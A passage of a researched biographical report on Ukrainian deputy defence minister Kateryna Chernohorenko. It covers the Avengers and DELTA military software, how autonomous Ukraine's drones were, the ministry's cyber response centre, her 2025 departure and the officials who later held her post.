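While Chernohorenko was in office, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* that the Avengers software finds 70% of the enemy equipment in video. At that rate, it misses 30 of every 100 vehicles that appear. By October, in Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*, Shmyhal was calling the figure 70% "accuracy" in detecting unique pieces of equipment. That could mean the same thing, or it could mean that 30 of every 100 detections are false alarms. An operator needs to know both how much equipment the software misses and how many of its detections are false,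 because software that flags almost everything will miss very little.

The ministry has not published the test footage or conditions. Digital State reports that Avengers can spot camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow and low light, but Shmyhal said in October that detection at night was still in development. He described the 2.2 seconds as an average, and it presumably excludes the time an operator needs to check the result.

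CSIS and the news outlets repeat these ministry numbers without testing them. The numbers are good evidence that Ukraine uses the software on a large scale, but they show little about how much difference it makes.

### Her statements on military AI

Most of Chernohorenko's public remarks on military AI are a sentence or two in a press release. In the announcement of the 12,000 detections, she called Avengers "unparalleled worldwide" for the quantity of video data it offers on enemy equipment. She wanted to expand its cloud computing and integrate AI with drones. In the same announcement, the ministry argued in its own text that AI lets operators decide faster and reduces mistakes from fatigue. Both claims are plausible, since nobody can stay fully attentive through hours of uneventful footage.

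After meeting Helsing, a German company that develops military AI, Chernohorenko said that AI tools "can change the course of war", according to Bukvy's *The use of AI can change the course of war*. Helsing was offering software that helps a drone hit its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator. This is useful because Russia jams so much of the front, but the operator may then be unable to call off the attack. She does not address this in her published remarks.

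Chernohorenko came closest to discussing the ethics of military AI in 2024, at the first meeting on a US-led political declaration about its responsible use. She said Ukraine used AI to save lives while Russia put it in Shahed attack drones that hit hospitals and orphanages, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine among world leaders in battlefield tech development, testing*. Her argument concerned who uses the technology and against whom. She did not address what should happen when a system picks the wrong target, a question that also arises for a defending army.

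By 2025 she was presenting the software to allies as a finished product. At a NATO conference in Helsinki, she called DELTA and Avengers "real combat tools" that let soldiers see more and react faster, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Battle-tested*. In London, she said that drones depend on the whole system around them and that DELTA lets soldiers coordinate "within minutes".

The sources consulted contain no interview in which Chernohorenko discusses autonomous weapons, human control or the risks of military AI. Other officials addressed these subjects, but their statements do not establish her view. Valerii Churkin, a fellow deputy minister, favoured fully autonomous systems that make their own decisions, according to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems*. *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, which the Government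 of Ukraine made to the United Nations in 2025, acknowledged that misuse of military AI carries "significant risks".

### How autonomous the weapons were

Churkin was describing a goal. In late 2024, CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that the armed forces were still using AI experimentally and overwhelmingly in supporting roles. The later CSIS study of AI-enabled warfare, based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, concluded that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". It defines autonomy as a system's ability to pursue a goal in complex, unpredictable conditions with little or no supervision.

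Ukraine had some partly autonomous drones. A small chip with a camera recognises a target, usually from about a kilometre away, and steers the drone the rest of the way. According to the study, this raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Some of the interviewees sell such equipment, so the improvement needs independent confirmation. These drones were rare. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when the country produced about two million drones of all kinds.

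In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv region, using only ground robots and drones. People steered the machines by remote control, although the attack resembled the autonomous warfare that Churkin wanted. According to CSIS, the military's long-term aim is to automate as much as possible while leaving the decision to attack to a human. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so leaving that decision to a human was a practice rather than a clearly defined rule.

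The ministry took up AI more systematically after Chernohorenko left. Mykhailo Fedorov, her former superior at the digital ministry and by then defence minister, announced the Defence AI Center on 17 March 2026, as Levytska (2026) reported in *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use*. The centre, supported by the British government, was to be the first of several, each for one area of warfare. Its planned work includes tools that units can use immediately and simulations for testing AI, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defense AI Center “A1”*.

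Danylo Tsvok, the centre's head, told the Associated Press (2026) that the future belongs to autonomous systems, but the aim is efficiency rather than "reaching 100% autonomy". He expected closely connected hardware and software to be able to secure front lines within three to five years.

An August article in Small Wars Journal (2026) described a reported test in which drones had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The report comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. If he is right, the CSIS finding no longer describes everything Ukraine is trying, though it remains the best account of the period when Chernohorenko was in office.

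The labelled footage behind Avengers may prove as important as the software. The Avengers team already let approved manufacturers train their own models on selected parts of the footage inside a protected system. The Insider reported that in May 2026, after meeting the head of the American software company Palantir, Fedorov described a similar exchange, in which partners train AI on real war data and Ukraine gets new technology sooner.

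### The cyber incident response centre

All this software gives Russian hackers more to attack. The ministry already had a cybersecurity team, and in September 2024 it created a separate cyber incident response centre with wider responsibilities, including cooperation with NATO countries. In The Record's *Ukraine's defense ministry launches military CERT to counter Russian cyberattacks* (2024), Chernohorenko told the reporter Daryna Antoniuk that creating the centre had been one of her main tasks since 2023. Other countries have similar military teams. Latvia set one up in 2018, and its deputy manager of cyber response said that belonging to a defence ministry helps with money and legal powers.

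In the same interview, Chernohorenko said that her team did not compromise security to meet deadlines or political promises. Reserve+ gives some reason to doubt this, because it had to be ready quickly for the new mobilisation law.

By July 2025 the centre had identified and analysed more than 5,000 cyberattacks in a year, about 14 a day. The Record does not define an attack, so the total could include anything from a phishing email to a serious break-in. The centre was only about ten months old, so the count may include some of the earlier team's work. Her Stanford profile also credits the centre with "preventing data breaches" and monitoring "Ukrainian cyberspace" around the clock. The count of analysed attacks does not measure how many breaches the centre prevented, and its main job was to protect the military and its networks, which are only part of Ukrainian cyberspace.

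Soldiers' own phones are harder to secure, and many soldiers use personal or donated devices for DELTA. Its developers made a protected area for the phone. Soldiers can install 68 approved apps from it, and the military can wipe it remotely if the phone is lost. CSIS reported that use of the protected area was growing but still voluntary, so a response centre alone could not secure every phone.

### The space directorate and the coalitions

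The Stanford University profile also credits Chernohorenko with having "initiated the creation" of a Space Policy Directorate in the defence ministry. It describes the result as a legal and institutional foundation for "global space security integration", but names no law, budget or project. Space policy matters to Ukraine's forces because DELTA depends on satellite images and Starlink. Her role is plausible given her portfolio, but the profile is the only evidence for it.

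The profile's largest claim is that she "formed and led" the Drone Coalition and the IT Coalition, the groups of partner states that pay for drones and digital systems for Ukraine, and raised over $3.3 billion in military aid. It does not divide the sum between the coalitions, separate pledges from money and equipment already delivered, or give dates for the total.

As deputy minister for digital development and former head of the Army of Drones, she was well placed to explain to partners what Ukraine needed, and she may well have persuaded some of them to give more. But the contributions came from other governments. Unless those governments confirm them, the $3.3 billion figure and the word "led" rest only on her profile.

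## Leaving office in July 2025: announcements and press reports

Chernohorenko's term began three weeks after a change of defence minister and ended about a week after the next one. On 17 July 2025 parliament made Yuliia Svyrydenko prime minister by 262 votes to 22 and approved her government, according to *Ukraine*, an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. Denys Shmyhal, the outgoing prime minister, replaced Rustem Umerov as defence minister, and the Ministry of Strategic Industries became part of the defence ministry. Umerov became secretary of the National Security and Defence Council on 18 July. On 21 July Zelenskyy presented Shmyhal to the ministry's staff and thanked Umerov and his team, according to the President of Ukraine's *Volodymyr Zelenskyy Introduces the new Minister of Defense* (2025).

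### From rumour to handover

The press reported Chernohorenko's departure before she confirmed it. dev.ua relayed a story from DOU, a Ukrainian website for IT workers, whose unnamed sources in government circles said that she and Valerii Churkin, the deputy minister for innovation, would leave. According to the story, the ministry would combine their areas, and people inside it already knew who the new deputy would be. Chernohorenko had not answered a request for comment when dev.ua published its report.

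She announced her departure on Facebook on 23 July. Protz (2025), in *Deputy defence minister Kateryna Chernohorenko resigns after two years in office*, quotes her as calling the post "the toughest and most responsible job of my life". She thanked Umerov for his confidence in her, and thanked her team for working 16-hour days. She listed Reserve+, Army+, DELTA and other projects as results, and said she hoped later digital deputies would keep up the pace. She gave no reason for leaving and did not mention any plans.

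The post also contained the line "We did not digitize chaos", according to Ukrainian News' *Deputy Defense Minister and head of Reserve+ and Army+ Kateryna Chernohorenko resigns*. Piechowska (2025) writes in *Rekonstrukcja ukraińskiego rządu*, a commentary for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, that critics had nicknamed Umerov's ministry the "ministry of chaos". Chernohorenko may have had the nickname in mind, or she may have meant only that her team simplified procedures before putting them online.

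Zelenskyy approved a new list of deputy defence ministers on 24 July, according to Ukrinform's *Cabinet of Ministers appoints Deputy Defense Ministers*. The Cabinet appointed six people, including Oksana Ferchuk, who took over digital work. The Ministry of Defence's biography, *Oksana Ferchuk*, dates her appointment to 25 July. Chernohorenko then said of the handover, "The transition is complete. I'm not ashamed. I'm proud of the team," as quoted in dev.ua's *"Transition is complete". Chernogorenko handed over the reins*.

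The unnamed sources were right that she would leave but wrong about the merger of the two areas, at least at the level of deputy ministers, where Ferchuk took digitalisation and Major Yurii Myronenko took innovation. Forbes Ukraine's sources, cited by The Record on 23 July, had named Ferchuk as a possible successor.

### The missing dismissal order

The exact date Chernohorenko legally left office is unconfirmed. No source found gives the number, date or stated ground of the Cabinet order dismissing her. Kyiv-Mohyla Academy gives only the month, July 2025.

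The gap between Chernohorenko's departure and Ferchuk's appointment was probably no more than two or three days. On 23 July her spokesperson told The Record that she would not comment until her resignation was official, so it was evidently still pending. By 25 July Ferchuk held a post with the same title.

Finding the order would settle the date but might not explain much. Later orders for other deputy defence ministers show how little they reveal:

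- Orders No. 46–50 of 21 January 2026, which removed five deputies, cite a paragraph of the law on central executive bodies, according to Interfax-Ukraine.
- Order No. 260 of 25 March 2026 dismissed Myronenko "at his own request", according to Ukrainian News' *Cabinet appoints Banik as Deputy Defense Minister instead of Myronenko*. The minister had in fact found him another job, as the ministry's inspector general.
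- Order No. 795-r of 19 August 2026 released Yevhen Khmara "of his own free will", as reported in prm.ua's *The Cabinet of Ministers dismissed Yevhen Khmara from the post*. Khmara was about to become defence minister.

The same wording can therefore cover a promotion, a sideways move or a real wish to leave. If Chernohorenko's order states that she left at her own request, it will not show whether somebody asked her to make that request. Umerov reportedly asked his predecessor's deputies to submit such requests in 2023.

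### Possible reasons

The only explanation in the press is that Chernohorenko left for "political" reasons, which The Record attributes to local media. Nobody can check this explanation because it comes without details or a named source. "Political" could mean a quarrel over policy, pressure from the president's office or a new minister who wanted his own people.

The decision may have come from above the ministry. The Cabinet has the legal power to appoint deputy ministers, but Zelenskyy approved the list first. OSW argues that in Ukraine the president's office makes the key decisions and the Cabinet carries them out. But none of the sources reports that anyone in that office objected to Chernohorenko.

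The timing better fits an ordinary change of team. dev.ua pointed out that Umerov had also removed the digital deputy he inherited, Vitalii Deineha. If people in the ministry knew her successor's name before she announced anything, the decision may not have been hers alone. But she could also have told Shmyhal privately that she was leaving, and he would then have looked for a replacement.

Shmyhal did not remove everyone who had worked under Umerov, though. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Minister of Defence Denys Shmyhal introduces new Deputy Ministers of Defence* gives the backgrounds of the six appointees:

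| Appointee | Earlier position |
|---|---|
| Ivan Havryliuk | First deputy defence minister until April 2025 |
| Serhii Boiev | First deputy defence minister from April 2025 |
| Yurii Myronenko | Head of the defence ministry's innovation centre, where he coordinated the introduction of DELTA |
| Oksana Ferchuk | Adviser to the defence minister on digital logistics |
| Anna Hvozdiar | Deputy minister of strategic industries |
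| Volodymyr Zaverukha | First deputy minister of strategic industries from May 2025, after senior posts at the defence ministry |

Five of the six had held senior or advisory jobs at the defence ministry under Umerov, and the sixth, Hvozdiar, came from the ministry that Shmyhal was absorbing. The change of minister explains why posts were open to negotiation, but not why Chernohorenko lost or gave up hers while Boiev stayed on.

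The law also does not seem to force every deputy out with the minister, although Hromadske's ministry source suggested in 2023 that it did. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, five deputies lost their posts and five stayed, including Ferchuk.

The wider reasons for the reshuffle do even less to explain Chernohorenko's departure. Piechowska writes that Shmyhal's main task was to bring order to the ministry, because foreign partners had lost trust in it over its opaque management and arbitrary decisions, including some about the Defence Procurement Agency. That might justify new leadership in general, but she does not criticise the ministry's digital work. OSW attributes the reshuffle mainly to corruption scandals around certain ministers and public demand for new faces. It does not mention Chernohorenko, and none of the reports on her departure accuses her of wrongdoing.

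Her announcement also came in a week when thousands of Ukrainians took to the streets, starting on 22 July, to protest against a law that critics said weakened the country's anti-corruption bodies. The Record described the protests as part of the background to her resignation, but no source found connects the two. She did not mention the law in the published parts of her announcement.

None of the later interviews found for this report explains why she left. Most likely, Shmyhal preferred someone else for the post, or she expected that he would and left before he could replace her. There is too little public evidence to tell which.

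### Work since July 2025

Chernohorenko has since combined teaching, consulting and a project for the courts. She is a senior lecturer at Kyiv-Mohyla Academy's Andrii Meleshevych School of Governance, where her course covers e-governance, document management and digital democracy. The Kyiv Independent's *The military branch behind Ukraine's battlefield apps turns to weapons bureaucracy*, from autumn 2025, places her at Kyiv-Mohyla Business School instead. Both may be right, since Stanford University's profile also lists her course for senior managers in the defence industry, "Chief Strategic Officer in Defence", without naming the school that offers it.

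The same profile describes her as a strategic adviser to Ukrainian and foreign defence technology companies on digital development and drone warfare. It names no clients, so it is hard to judge how much of this work she does.

On 12 November 2025 she took charge of the digitalisation programme of the High Qualification Commission of Judges, which selects and assesses judges in Ukraine. The Legislative Change Laboratory carries out the programme. The work is closer to her training as a lawyer than anything she did at the defence ministry. Her university biography gives no budget, list of planned systems or results, so it is too early to compare the programme with Reserve+ or Army+.

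In the Kyiv Independent article, Chernohorenko described a "Leviathan Syndrome", the tendency of government to enlarge itself, and said that a bigger government becomes "less nimble and less effective". She made the remark shortly after the defence ministry had absorbed another ministry, but the article does not present it as criticism of the merger. It places the remark beside the more general point that apps can reduce paperwork and corruption. She did not rule out returning to public service.

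The Cabinet appointed Chernohorenko in September 2023, as Interfax-Ukraine reported at the time, so the article is wrong to say that she had led the operation since early 2023.

### The directorate under Ferchuk

Ferchuk came from business rather than digital government. She graduated in biology in 1997 and spent most of her career in telecoms, pay television and parcel delivery. The ministry's announcement describes her as a former director of Prozorro, the state's public procurement system. Her official biography says, more precisely, that she ran Zakupki.Prom.ua, a platform that connected suppliers to Prozorro. She also led the launch of Vchasno, a service for exchanging electronic documents.

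From 2022 she had coordinated the defence ministry's introduction of LOGFAS, NATO's logistics software, and overseen a medical information system and an SAP system for managing military supplies. The minister's advisers, as well as Chernohorenko's team, had therefore handled some of the ministry's digital work.

Under Ferchuk, the directorate focused more on supply and the management of troops at the front. She told the Kyiv Independent that she wanted a single register of weapons contractors, linked to the ordering system DOT-Chain and to front-line units. Units could review what they received, which should make it harder for a supplier to take an advance payment and deliver poor equipment or nothing.

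The General Staff announced another new system, Impulse, in early September 2025. It records which soldiers are physically present at which positions, and the ministry planned to make it compulsory for all units. Army+ could not record this. Artem Romaniukov, who had returned as head of the directorate, told the newspaper that the app did not contain his rank, unit, weapon or how much pay the army owed him. A commander could approve a soldier's request in Army+ without the state having a complete record of that soldier.

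The September update to Army+ began to fill some of these gaps by letting the app record why soldiers asked to transfer, for example because they considered their commander incompetent or were returning after leaving their unit without permission. Soldiers could already request transfers under Chernohorenko, but the army could now use their reasons to see which units people were trying to leave. How useful this is depends on whether soldiers feel safe criticising their commanders in an official app.

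Collecting all this also makes a breach more damaging. Ferchuk said that Russian cyberattacks came "constantly, every hour", and that Russian troops might capture soldiers along with their phones. The directorate responded by spreading data across many data centres, giving each user only what the job requires and cutting off a captured soldier's access as soon as possible. The last step works only if somebody reports the capture quickly, which is difficult when a position has lost contact.

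Ferchuk went further with one of her predecessor's main aims. Chernohorenko had wanted visits to recruitment centres to become optional, while Ferchuk hoped that Reserve+ would one day replace the centres altogether. She also had some of the same staff. Romaniukov and Oleh Berestovyi, the head of IT, had both left in April 2025, when dev.ua's *The head of the IT department at the Ministry of Defense* reported on a wider departure of servicemen with IT backgrounds. Both were back by autumn. The government had merged Romaniukov's new ministry into the defence ministry, and Berestovyi's reasons are unknown, so their return after Chernohorenko's exit was not necessarily a judgement on her.

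### Later holders of the post

Fedorov replaced Shmyhal as minister on 14 January 2026 and brought in former colleagues from the digital ministry. Oleksii Vyskub became first deputy minister on 5 February under Order No. 103-r, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Oleksii Vyskub*. The ministry's *Government approves updated roster of Deputy Ministers at the Ministry of Defence* shows that Ferchuk still led digitalisation. It also credits Vyskub with rolling out the Army of Drones. Chernohorenko had headed that project, so she was not the only official with a claim to it.

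In March Mstyslav Banik, who had led the development of Army+ and Reserve+ as the ministry's head of digital products, also became a deputy minister, but for procurement reform rather than digital development. In May the Cabinet dismissed Havryliuk and another deputy, Yevhen Moisiuk, according to *Ukraine's Cabinet Dismisses Two Deputy Defense Ministers* by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption watchdog. NAKO did not name Ferchuk.

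It is unclear when Ferchuk left. Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 (Euronews, *Zelenskyy dismisses Ukraine's popular defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov*, 2026), and Khmara took over, at first as acting minister. The government then appointed Boiev and Liubov Halan as Khmara's first two deputies. Boiev had already been a deputy under Fedorov, so the change of minister had probably ended his earlier appointment. Ferchuk's may have ended at the same time, but no source found confirms this.

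The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced her successor, Major Oleksii Reva, on 24 September 2026. Reva had led project teams in the ministry and helped create Army+ and Impulse. His priorities include Army+, Reserve+ and DELTA, which the ministry wants to join with its other tools in a single system. The ministry also plans to open its software market to more Ukrainian companies so that soldiers' requests become working products sooner.
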